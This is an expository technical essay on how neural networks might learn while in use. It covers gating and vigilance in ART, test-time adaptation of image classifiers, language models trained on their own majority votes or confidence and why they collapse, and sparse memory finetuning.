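Suppose the template for birds contains wings, feathers, a beak, eggs, flight and song. A penguin arrives with wings, feathers, a beak, eggs and swimming. Four of its five features are in the template, so the match is 0.8. If vigilance is 0.7, the penguin passes, and the network reduces the template to the four shared features. If vigilance is 0.9, the penguin fails and gets its own category, and the bird template keeps flight and song.

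The vigilance test protects old memories from unrelated inputs, and *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) describes ART algorithms as typically immune to catastrophic forgetting. But an ART 1 template can only lose features, so if a mistaken input passes the test and removes some, the template never recovers them. An input that fails the test is still stored as a new category, even if it is nonsense. The test therefore controls which memory changes, but does little to ensure that what is learned is true.

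A later design, unified ART, comes closer to the full proposal. It combines an ART network with a controller that chooses actions. The controller can learn only when it receives a label or a reward. When neither arrives, the ART network continues to sort inputs into categories, so the system can become familiar with a situation without changing what it does there.

The argument for gates rests partly on experiments, which have shown that synapses can hold a trace for seconds and that hippocampal activity recurs during rest. It also draws on a theory that the brain restricts transfer to what is predictable. Its three premises concern data and algorithms, so engineers can test them without reference to the brain. Its conclusion, that a live learner needs all five decisions, is a design proposal. Evidence from brains suggests that gating can work, but it cannot establish that a machine with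 a cleaner signal needs it.

### What trained the gate?

A gate that selects which experiences a network learns from must contain some knowledge of which ones are worthwhile. If the gate learned this, something must have selected the experiences it learned from, and that selector would have needed the same kind of knowledge. Ziv Bar-Joseph, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a practical version of the problem to Communications of the ACM: "how do you know that something new has happened?"

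In animals, the judgment of what is learned comes largely from evolution. Sun and colleagues accept that judging how predictable the world is takes prior knowledge, and suggest that evolution, development and a lifetime of learning could supply it. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated how selection can prepare a learner. In each generation they trained a group of networks by gradient descent and let the best learners reproduce. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with some random noise added, so they did not inherit what their parents had learned.

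After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks could learn a set of facts about plants and animals in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The evolved networks still performed poorly at the task before training. The journal eLife rated the evidence incomplete. The evidence also supports the reply only by analogy, because the simulation evolved starting weights rather than a gate, and the networks learned the same task that had been used to select them.

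For machines, training before release can take evolution's place. The learned rules that control the memory in Titans are one example. An earlier one came from Thomas Miconi and colleagues at Uber in 2018. In their networks, each connection has a fixed weight and a Hebbian trace that changes during use, and they combine as follows:

effective weight = fixed weight + plasticity coefficient × trace

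If a connection has a fixed weight of 0.5, a coefficient of 0.2 and a trace of 1, its effective weight is 0.7. If the coefficient is 0, the effective weight stays at 0.5 whatever happens during use. Training sets the coefficients in advance, so it determines which connections experience can change. Miconi next aimed to build a network that would set its own coefficients while in use.

*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation, similarly argues that a system's control over its own thinking should be learnable. It adds that current AI systems are often poor at detecting their errors and judging how confident to be. That is a difficulty for any gate that has to learn while the network is in use, since it would need to detect when it had let in something wrong.

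Outside verification avoids the regress in another way. A proof checker can approve a new theorem without judging whether it matters, and a receipt can settle whether a taxi fare was 6 euros or 60. But these checks establish only that a lesson is correct, so a proof checker would also approve a million correct but trivial theorems. There is also no such check for most conversations.

The regress therefore stops at survival, at the developer's training data or at a check against the world. But the objection does show that a gate can't create a training signal. It applies a signal from elsewhere to new experience, and its decisions are guesses on any subject that signal never covered.

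### Gates that age and gates that drift

Even a well-trained gate can become outdated. Suppose the taxi program rejects any fare that differs from its prediction by more than 20 per cent. This rule keeps out the 60-euro typing error. But if the tariff rises from 3 to 4 euros per kilometre, a 2 km trip costs 8 euros and the program predicts 6. Every correct fare is now a third higher than predicted, so the gate rejects them all and the program never learns the new price.

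The same gate can also let the program drift. If the program adopts each accepted fare in full, a dishonest driver can report a fare 15 per cent above the program's prediction, wait for the update, and do it again. After five reports the predicted fare has doubled, although the rule never changed. The developer could prevent this by comparing fares with a frozen copy of the program, but the frozen copy would go out of date.

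Letting the gate adjust itself creates a different problem. If it relaxes after ten fares in a row agree, it will accept the new tariff, but also ten false reports from drivers working together. In ART, vigilance is the most important setting, and Brito da Silva and colleagues note that engineers often choose it by trial and error. Adjusting it while the network learns was still an open problem when they wrote.

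The brain's gate is partly adjustable because the animal learns the expected reward in the three-factor rule. This lets learning stop once a task is familiar, but a wrong expectation produces a wrong signal. Sun and colleagues suggest that extreme errors in regulating memory transfer could be related to post-traumatic stress disorder.

Developers could compromise by keeping the gate fixed during use and retraining it at each release, with tests in between. The gate could then be at most a few months out of date, and nobody could use repeated inputs to make it gradually accept more. This compromise applies the argument for fixed weights to a smaller part of the system.

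### Whether crude rules would do

Much of what this literature describes is simpler than the word "judgement" suggests. The vigilance test compares a fraction with a threshold, and the dopamine signal is roughly a single number. If such rules are enough, a network that learns while in use may not need anything more elaborate to judge what it learns.

Tozzi (2026), in *Internally triggered retrospective learning in neural networks*, tried a rule of this kind on a simulated network with 12 inputs. The network changed its weights only when its prediction error rose more than 2.2 standard deviations above the recent average, and never within 7.5 seconds of the last change. It made 19 updates in 180 seconds, mostly around disturbances in the input. However, the waiting period alone would have limited it to about 24 updates, so the error threshold only partly explains the small number. Tozzi also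 measured when and how far the weights moved, which doesn't establish that the network got better at a task.

Surprise alone is a poor guide to what is worth learning. The 60-euro typing error and the new tariff are both surprising, but only the tariff should be learned. The biological theories also seem to disagree about surprise, since novelty signals favour unexpected events and Sun and colleagues' supervisor favours predictable ones. The theories are compatible if surprising events enter a temporary store first and reach the lasting weights only when later experience confirms them. The typing error would then stay in the temporary store, because no other fare resembles it, and the new tariff would reach the lasting weights after enough trips.

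Two crude rules could therefore do much to decide whether to learn, how strongly, and whether to keep the result, but they help much less in deciding what lesson to draw. If ten drivers report 60 euros for a trip to the airport, counting the reports won't show whether the airport has a new surcharge or the drivers have agreed to cheat. Sun and colleagues see the same weakness in people, since a brain that judged reliability by frequency would absorb common misinformation and neglect a rare remark from someone wise.

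## Whether a model can learn from its own answers

A gate applies a training signal that must come from elsewhere. If a model's own answers could supply that signal, the model could improve on any stream of questions without labels, ratings or checks against the world. The taxi program cannot learn this way, because a prediction used as its own target has an error of zero. An image classifier or a language model might, because it spreads probability over several possible answers. If its most probable answer is usually right, training it to give that answer more often should remove some of its mistakes.

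### Image classifiers that sharpen their predictions

*Tent* (2020) describes a method that many later ones build on. It adapts a trained classifier to unfamiliar pictures, such as photographs taken in fog, by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum is over all answers. A prediction of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog has an entropy of 0.61. At 90 and 10 per cent the entropy is 0.33, and at full certainty it is zero. For each batch of pictures, Tent takes a gradient step to lower the entropy. The formula contains no label, so if the picture shows a dog, moving from 70 to 90 per cent cat still counts as an improvement, even though the probability of the right answer falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

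Tent leaves most of the weights unchanged and adjusts only a scale and a shift in the layers that standardise the network's internal signals. These layers also recompute the mean and variance of the signals for each batch. The paper acknowledges that too much progress on a stand-in task can harm performance on the real one, and that other methods limit their updates for this reason, but it argues that updates based on entropy need no such limits.

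Longer tests contradicted this. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 7.5 million pictures per run, ten times as long as its predecessor. Each picture has two kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, and one gradually fades as the other grows. The difficulty stays constant throughout a run, so any fall in accuracy comes from the updates. The paper counts a model as collapsed once it does worse than a copy that never adapts, which is a broader definition than usual.

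The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a standard classifier over nine runs at each difficulty. CoTTA and EATA are later methods that include safeguards against collapse.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New mean and variance only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
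| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Of the leading methods, only EATA kept scoring higher than the model that never adapts. It filters its training pictures and penalises large changes to the weights. But on a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA scored 38.5 per cent at medium difficulty, below the unadapted model's 42.0.

RDumb, the researchers' deliberately simple method, learns from its own predictions. Its updates are episodic because it restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. It matched or beat EATA in nearly all the main comparisons. Resets work because the benefit comes early. Without them, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then slowly declined.

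More than half of RDumb's gain at the easy level came without learning from the model's own answers. Recomputing the mean and variance, with no gradient steps, raised accuracy from 34.1 to 42.6 per cent. Learning from the model's answers added less than 7 points to that, and only because of the resets.

The benchmark also shows that a developer could easily miss a collapse. On the older, shorter sequence, a version of EATA without the penalty scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 18.0 for the unadapted model. At medium difficulty on the longer benchmark, it ended with an average of 1.1 per cent. Press and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the weights, which grew steadily larger, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed.

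### Votes and confidence as rewards

With language models, researchers usually turn the model's own answers into rewards. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model attempts the same question several times, and a program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. Attempts that end in that answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five attempts that reached 12 receive the reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely, whether or not 12 is correct.

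Other methods reward the model's confidence in a single attempt. Some multiply the probabilities it gave to the tokens it chose, and some favor low entropy, as Tent does. Another measure, self-certainty, is how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. These rewards don't need a final answer that a program can compare across attempts, a requirement that makes voting better suited to mathematics than to essays or advice.

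Taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the result more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong through bad luck in a small sample from votes that are wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40 per cent of the time. With five attempts, the vote produces the correct label 32 per cent of the time, because a small sample can by luck contain more right answers than wrong ones. With 65 attempts, this happens only about 5 per cent of the time.

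Wang and colleagues conclude that a model generally cannot tell when its most common answer is wrong without outside supervision, because a decisive vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Their method therefore addresses only the sampling problem, by making more cautious updates when the vote is split. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) try to recover correct minority answers by also weighing how similar the attempts' reasoning is and how confident the model was, and they derive conditions under which this overturns a wrong vote. This extra evidence comes from the same model, so it helps only if the model reasons more consistently, or more confidently, when it is right.

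### Why the favourite answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when a model trains on its own votes for many rounds. In their analysis, training rewards the model for matching the vote and penalises it for moving away from its current version. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If each round reached the best possible balance between the two, the odds of the favoured answer, meaning its probability divided by that of all the others combined, would grow by a fixed factor:

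new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, the factor is *e*, or about 2.72. An answer with a probability of 60 per cent has odds of 1.5. One round raises the odds to 4.1, a probability of 80 per cent, and two more rounds raise the probability to 92 and then 97 per cent. The formula gives the same increase whether or not the answer is correct. If it is wrong, and the right answer had the other 40 per cent, the right answer falls to 20, 8 and then 3 per cent.

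A real training step covers only part of this distance, so the process takes longer. He and colleagues prove that the model still ends up certain of the answer it initially favoured, provided that this answer remains the favourite and every step increases its share. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to rewards based on confidence.

Sharpening can raise a model's score without correcting its most probable answer on any problem. Suppose the model gives the right answer with a probability of 60 per cent on 70 problems out of 100, and 40 per cent on the other 30, where it gives a single wrong answer the rest of the time. It gets 54 problems right on average at first, and about 69 after three rounds of sharpening. Sharpening can't raise the score above 70, which the model could have reached from the start by taking a majority vote among many sampled answers to each problem.

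He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one.

### Gains that reverse

In larger experiments, He and colleagues used majority votes to train a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Its accuracy rose at first, at least matching that of a model trained with the correct answers, then fell while the votes kept growing more unanimous. The researchers tried different training settings with five kinds of reward, and the model eventually got worse in nearly every run. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes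 through the problems.

The sharpening formula explains the rise better than the fall. If the model only became more certain of the answers it initially favoured, accuracy would level off, as it does at 70 in the example. For accuracy to drop, the model must stop favouring some right answers. This can happen because all the problems share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. The reward doesn't prevent this, since a model that answered "0" to every question would earn a perfect score because all its attempts would agree.

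The type of reward affected how the model failed. Rewards based on votes or self-certainty led to a gradual decline. Multiplying token probabilities favoured very short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, for example, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging a confidence measure over the tokens removes the advantage of short answers, but the model then raised its average by repeating predictable text.

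How soon a model failed depended heavily on what it had learned beforehand. When He and colleagues trained several models on votes, one with 8 billion weights was receiving almost no correct rewards by step 40. A much smaller one failed at about step 200, but for a version of it with extra training in reasoning, more than 80 per cent of rewards were still correct at the end.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more subjects in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and reached a similar conclusion. They trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links). Voting helped only on mathematics and science, and only for the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model with 3 billion weights improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single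 output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. An earlier comparison by He and colleagues had found self-certainty to be one of the slowest rewards to fail, but it covered one model and a single pass through the data.

These tests were easier than live use in one respect, because Rahman and colleagues used the correct answers to keep only problems that a model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. An operator with unlabelled questions could not do this, so a live model would also train on questions that it never gets right.

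The researchers also found a partial remedy. A Llama model with 3 billion weights had failed to learn from votes, but it improved if they first trained it on worked reasoning with verified answers. It improved more if they also trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions alone did not have this effect. The remedy requires outside supervision before the model starts learning from its own answers.

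The alternative is to keep some outside check during learning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking answers with a tool can stop this. In a study by He and colleagues, a model checked its own work on a puzzle that asks for a sum reaching a target number, where checking is much easier than solving. The check became less reliable around step 200 and then recovered, and the model kept improving. Self-checking may therefore work on tasks where answers are much easier to check than to find, but a model that doesn't know whether a tax rule has changed can't find out by rereading its answer.

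### Small sets of questions

Collapse did not occur in every experiment. He and colleagues trained their model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Its performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but deteriorated with 512 or more. In another test, they trained it on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition, using only its own votes. It improved on those problems and on a different competition, without collapsing.

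Training on a small set of problems could help even when nearly all the votes were wrong. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the model clearly favoured a wrong answer. After 100 steps, every vote in training was still wrong, but the model had improved on two other sets of problems.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems makes only local changes to the model. They found that its predictions moved about twice as far from the original model's with 512 problems as with 32. Another, simpler reason may be that most of the learning can stop quickly when a small set repeats. These methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. Once all attempts agree, they all earn 1, the average is 1, and the question no longer changes the weights.

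This result supports short, episodic updates on a fixed set of questions, but their benefit is more limited than it might seem. Someone who had asked the model those 32 problems would have received the same wrong answers with more confidence. The model improved on other questions, which sharpening its answers to one problem at a time cannot explain.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

*TTRL* contains a similar puzzle. In its tests on 500 mathematics problems, voting accuracy rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent after training, and even the model's single answers became more accurate than its original votes. In the example with 100 problems, that would mean passing the limit of 70. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation, which is also the best defence of training a model on its own answers.

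They argue that questions should be considered together, because training adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies the total to weights that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own update caused less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong vote therefore has little effect even on its own question, but wrong votes matter when many of them push the weights in the same direction.

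As with errors that recur over time, those that share a direction add up, while unrelated ones partly cancel. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the one that correct answers would have produced, and split the difference into two parts. Shrinkage means that the model moves less far in the right direction, which is much like using a lower learning rate. Misdirection, *R*, is the length of the sideways part, relative to the length of the correct update:

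R² = ε × a² × [1 + (εB − 1) × c₁] ÷ [1 + (B − 1) × c₂]

*B* is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong vote. *a* is the typical size of one question's error relative to that of one question's correct update. *c*₁ measures how closely the errors on different questions align in direction, and *c*₂ measures the same for the correct updates. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

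Suppose 30 per cent of the votes are wrong, *a* is 1 and *c*₂ is 0.02, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. The table compares unrelated errors (*c*₁ = 0) with errors that share a direction (*c*₁ = 0.04).

| Questions in batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

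Enlarging the batch can make misdirection as small as the developer likes if the errors are unrelated, but never brings it below 0.42 if the errors are shared. In a batch of eight, misdirection is almost equally bad in both cases, because there are too few questions for the unrelated errors to cancel out.

### Testing the cancellation

To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues compared updates from votes with updates from correct answers in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In one Qwen model, two updates from correct answers to different questions had a cosine of only 0.842, and an update from votes and one from correct answers had a cosine of 0.834. The largest gap was in a Llama model, where the corresponding cosines were 0.438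 and 0.399. After correcting for the randomness in which questions each update used, the researchers estimated a cosine of about 1 between the two kinds of update in all five models.

The main comparison left out questions on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, because scoring those attempts against the correct answers produces no update, though scoring them by vote often does. For one model, including these questions left the estimated average direction about the same but raised misdirection in the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. A model learning while in use would have to include them because it couldn't identify them.

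In the clearest test, the researchers took correct rewards for one model's attempts and deliberately flipped some of them, so that right attempts counted as wrong and wrong ones as right. When they flipped 30 per cent at random, the update kept its direction. In theory it should shrink to 40 per cent of its length, because each flipped reward also cancels a correct one. They then flipped rewards by a rule, choosing the longest right attempts and the shortest wrong ones. With 20 per cent flipped, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29, and with about 30 per cent flipped it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

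This could explain why confidence rewards tend to do worse than votes. A vote differs from the correct answer only when the most common answer is wrong, and the resulting errors were mostly specific to each question. A confidence reward favours the same style of response on every question, so its errors share a direction. In the same model, self-certainty produced a cosine of 0.90.

Wilson and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion weights on votes among its own answers, without telling it which were correct, and tested it on 134 hard problems that it had not trained on. Before training, its vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the vote was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times the rate expected from chance differences between samples. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

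Training on correct answers still worked better than training on the model's own votes. On a set of 500 problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's vote from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5. The gap was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model more likely to give, on its first attempt, an answer it could already have found by voting.

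Part of the reason may be that small errors add up. Errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for correct updates but above zero, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The model trained on votes also put increasing weight on wrong favourites, while the other model did not. But doubling the batch did not close the gap, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that something besides misdirected individual steps must be involved, though they have not identified it.

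### Cancellation and collapse

He and colleagues describe votes as reinforcing the answers a model already tends to give, while Wilson and colleagues find that votes point the model in the right direction. The length of training explains much of this apparent conflict. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 questions, less than a quarter of one pass through their data. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about four passes, so a model could follow the correct direction closely at the start and still collapse later.

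For that to happen, the errors would have to become more alike during training. A model that gives the same answer to every question is an extreme example, because every question's update then goes in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found no such trend at the checkpoints they examined, up to step 20, but they did not investigate a sharp increase in the randomness of the model's outputs after step 15. Nobody appears to have measured how alike the errors are in a model that is about to collapse, and that measurement would do the most to settle the disagreement.

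Wilson and colleagues' account partly fits the findings on small sets, because it explains how training on wrong votes can improve answers to other questions. But they also expect trouble when a model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate, and He and colleagues' model went through 32 problems hundreds of times without collapsing. That result is compatible with the account if the trouble is confined to the repeated questions, on which the model did become firmly wrong.

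Rahman and colleagues' results on noisy labels also suggest that the kind of error matters. They replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, so the errors varied from question to question. Most models tolerated this for 30 per cent of the questions, and Qwen models working on mathematics and science tolerated it for 70 per cent. Llama models got worse when 50 per cent of the answers were replaced, so a model's earlier training matters too.

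### One user's questions

None of these experiments trained a model on one person's questions as they arrived, so their consequences for live learning can only be inferred. They suggest it would work less well, because wrong votes don't cancel out when questions are few or related, and one person's questions are often both.

Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot eight questions a day, and the chatbot updates its weights each evening using its own votes. With batches of eight questions, in three models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own update accounted for 3 to 30 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote would therefore influence the output on its own question much more than in a batch of 64.

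Suppose a tax threshold changed after the chatbot's training ended. Its attempts will mostly agree on the old figure, so every question that depends on the threshold will produce a similar wrong vote. Waiting a month to collect 240 questions would not help much, because these errors would not cancel out. The accountant will also ask about the threshold again, so the same error will recur in later updates. Outdated knowledge is one of the main reasons for wanting a model to learn during use, but the model's own answers help least with it because none of them contains the new figure.

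The small-set results are somewhat reassuring about a temporary update on a fixed list of questions, but less so about a persistent one. A short list that repeats soon runs out of disagreements for the model to train on. At eight questions a day, the accountant would pass 512 questions in about two months, and new questions would keep producing disagreements.

An operator could take the votes from a frozen copy of the model, so that errors from one update would not affect the next day's labels. Wilson and colleagues tried something similar and found that the frozen model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's. But the frozen model's votes produced only 63 per cent of the correct update, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's.

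Combining questions from thousands of users would restore the large, varied batches in which unrelated errors cancel. This would work well for subjects like mathematics, where a capable model's mistakes tend to differ from one problem to the next. But when accountants asked about the tax threshold, the model's most common answer would still be the old one, and the shared update would make it more likely to give that answer to every user.

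## How well existing gates choose what to learn

The accountant's chatbot would not reinforce the old tax threshold if a gate kept those questions out of the update. Engineers have built gates for each of the five decisions a live learner faces, though each gate usually handles only one. Their experiments suggest that a gate can limit the damage to what a network has already learned, but provide much less evidence that it can distinguish true information from false.

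### Skipping uncertain pictures

The simplest gates decide only whether to learn from an input. Niu and colleagues designed two of them for image classifiers that train on their own predictions, as Tent does. EATA (2022) skips images the model is uncertain about, because its predictions for them are more likely to be wrong. SAR (2023) also tries to skip images that would disrupt the weights, and it resets the model if the model becomes extremely confident.

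A filter that accepts only predictions with an entropy below 0.5 would skip a picture the model rates as 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, but accept one it rates as 90 per cent cat and 10 per cent dog. If the second picture shows a dog, the model trains on a mistake the filter cannot detect.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran both methods on the long benchmark that Press and colleagues introduced. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Filter alone" is EATA without its penalty on large weight changes.

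| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| Filter alone | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |

The filter helped at the easy level, made little difference at the medium level and hurt at the hard level. Adding the penalty, which limits how far the weights move, doubled accuracy at the medium level. Much of EATA's stability therefore comes from this limit, regardless of which pictures it selects. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7 per cent accuracy for EATA at the hard level, so the result there seems to depend on implementation details.

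SAR was more accurate than the unadapted model at all three levels, but Press and colleagues had achieved higher accuracy than SAR at each level just by recomputing the mean and variance. In another test, which cycled through four styles of picture 20 times, SAR's accuracy fell from 40.9 per cent in the first round to 33.1 per cent in the last, compared with 32.5 per cent for the unadapted model.

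At the hard level, the unadapted model recognises about one picture in 80, so a filter has very few correct predictions to select. A fixed threshold also lets more mistakes through as the model drifts towards collapse, because the model becomes more confident.

### Learning how strongly to change

A gate can also let an experience change the weights a little or a lot. In Miconi's 2018 networks, training fixed in advance how much each connection could change. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, let the network control this itself while in use. In the simplest form of the idea, the network produces a modulating signal alongside its ordinary output, and the signal scales each change to a connection's trace:

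new trace = old trace + modulating signal × joint activity

If the joint activity of two neurons is 0.5, a signal of 0.8 raises the trace by 0.4, a signal of zero leaves it unchanged, and a signal of −0.8 lowers it by 0.4. With a plasticity coefficient of 0.2, the 0.4 increase in the trace raises the effective weight by 0.08. Before release, gradient descent trains the network to produce useful signals, so the gate needs no labels afterwards.

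Miconi and colleagues reported that modulation improved performance on tasks with rewards or labels. In one comparison, modulated LSTMs with millions of weights predicted text better than standard LSTMs of the same size. The LSTM is an older design than the Transformer. The memory in Titans has a more recent gate of the same kind, which computes a learning rate and a rate of forgetting for each token.

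Both gates learned which changes were helpful from a training loss. This works as long as live data resemble the training data. If a network learned to make large changes after surprising text because such text was usually informative in training, it would also make large changes when a user typed something surprising and false.

### Writing the study material

Even when an experience is worth learning from, the raw text may be poor training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a program trains a low-rank adapter on the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

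For each of 50 passages, the model writes five versions of the training material, and the program tries each version in three separate training runs. The program keeps the version that led to the best answers and trains the model to write similar ones. Zweiger and colleagues did two rounds of this with a model with 7 billion weights, then tested it on new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

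| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so the rewriting matters a great deal. How much the test contributes is less clear, because a different prompt could achieve as much. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy reached 49.4 per cent, more than SEAL achieved with lists of implications. Two rounds of training using the same prompt raised accuracy to 55.6 per cent.

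In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer 20 per cent of the time at first, and 72.5 per cent after it had learned from test results which choices worked. A configuration designed by people solved all the puzzles. The experiment used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that training on varied examples could solve.

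SEAL needs questions with known answers only while it learns to write notes. Afterwards it can write notes on any passage, and nothing in the method would stop it from writing good notes on a false one. The training is also slow, because each trial update takes 30 to 45 seconds to train and test. A round of 750 takes about six hours on two high-end chips.

Zweiger and colleagues also updated the model on one new passage after another, retesting it on the earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, although the model did not collapse. SEAL's reward had depended only on the current passage, so training did not favour notes that preserved accuracy on the others. The researchers suggested penalising forgetting in the reward.

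### Choosing which weights to change

Another way to reduce forgetting is to confine each update to weights that little else depends on. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its MLPs with a memory of a million slots, and each token reads only 128 of them. Some slots serve many purposes, such as grammar, while others matter only for a few subjects.

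For each batch of new material, the method scores the slots that the model read:

score = slot's share of reads × ln[(B + 1) ÷ (b + 1)]

Here *B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *b* is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. If *B* is 1,000, a slot that accounts for 0.5 per cent of the new reads and was used in nine ordinary batches scores 0.005 × ln(1,001 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.023. A slot that accounts for 2 per cent of the new reads but was used in 999 ordinary batches scores only about 0.00002. The method updates the slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

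Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 quiz facts one after another, updating 500 slots at a time. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a low-rank adapter and 89 per cent for full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

Part of this advantage came from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. The researchers used a simpler one for the sparse method because it reduced forgetting further. It also reduced forgetting in the other two methods, but it reduced learning too. At one setting, the adapter scored 0.58 on the new facts, whereas the sparse method scored above 0.7. When all three methods used the same optimiser, the sparse method still caused less forgetting.

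The choice of slots also affected forgetting. Updating every slot the model had read caused more of it, as did picking slots by their share of reads alone. Replacing the sample of ordinary text with the quiz facts also made forgetting worse, because the score no longer protected slots that other subjects relied on. The gate's success therefore depended on a good sample of what to preserve.

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights, which damaged the model at first, and it needed further training to recover. They compared the original score for choosing memory slots with one based on surprise, which favours slots that the new material uses much more than ordinary text does. The original score preserved old knowledge better on one set of questions, and the surprise score did better on another.

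The same four researchers later tested the method on medical exam questions in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The method raised the model's exam score by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of older abilities within about a point of the original. Low-rank and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but also caused more forgetting. Lin and colleagues had not found this trade-off with quiz facts.

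Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, leave the choice of weights to the model. Their method, SCoL, has the model read a passage and name up to ten of its own layers for an adapter to change. In training, it rewards each choice as follows:

reward = learning − λ × forgetting

Learning is the accuracy on questions about the new passage, forgetting is the average fall in accuracy on questions about earlier passages, and λ sets their relative importance. If λ is 1, a choice with learning of 0.6 and forgetting of 0.1 scores 0.5, while a choice with learning of 0.7 and forgetting of 0.3 scores only 0.4. The program tries ten choices for each passage and keeps the best, so the model learns to choose while its weights are changing. After this training, the model makes one choice per passage without testing it.

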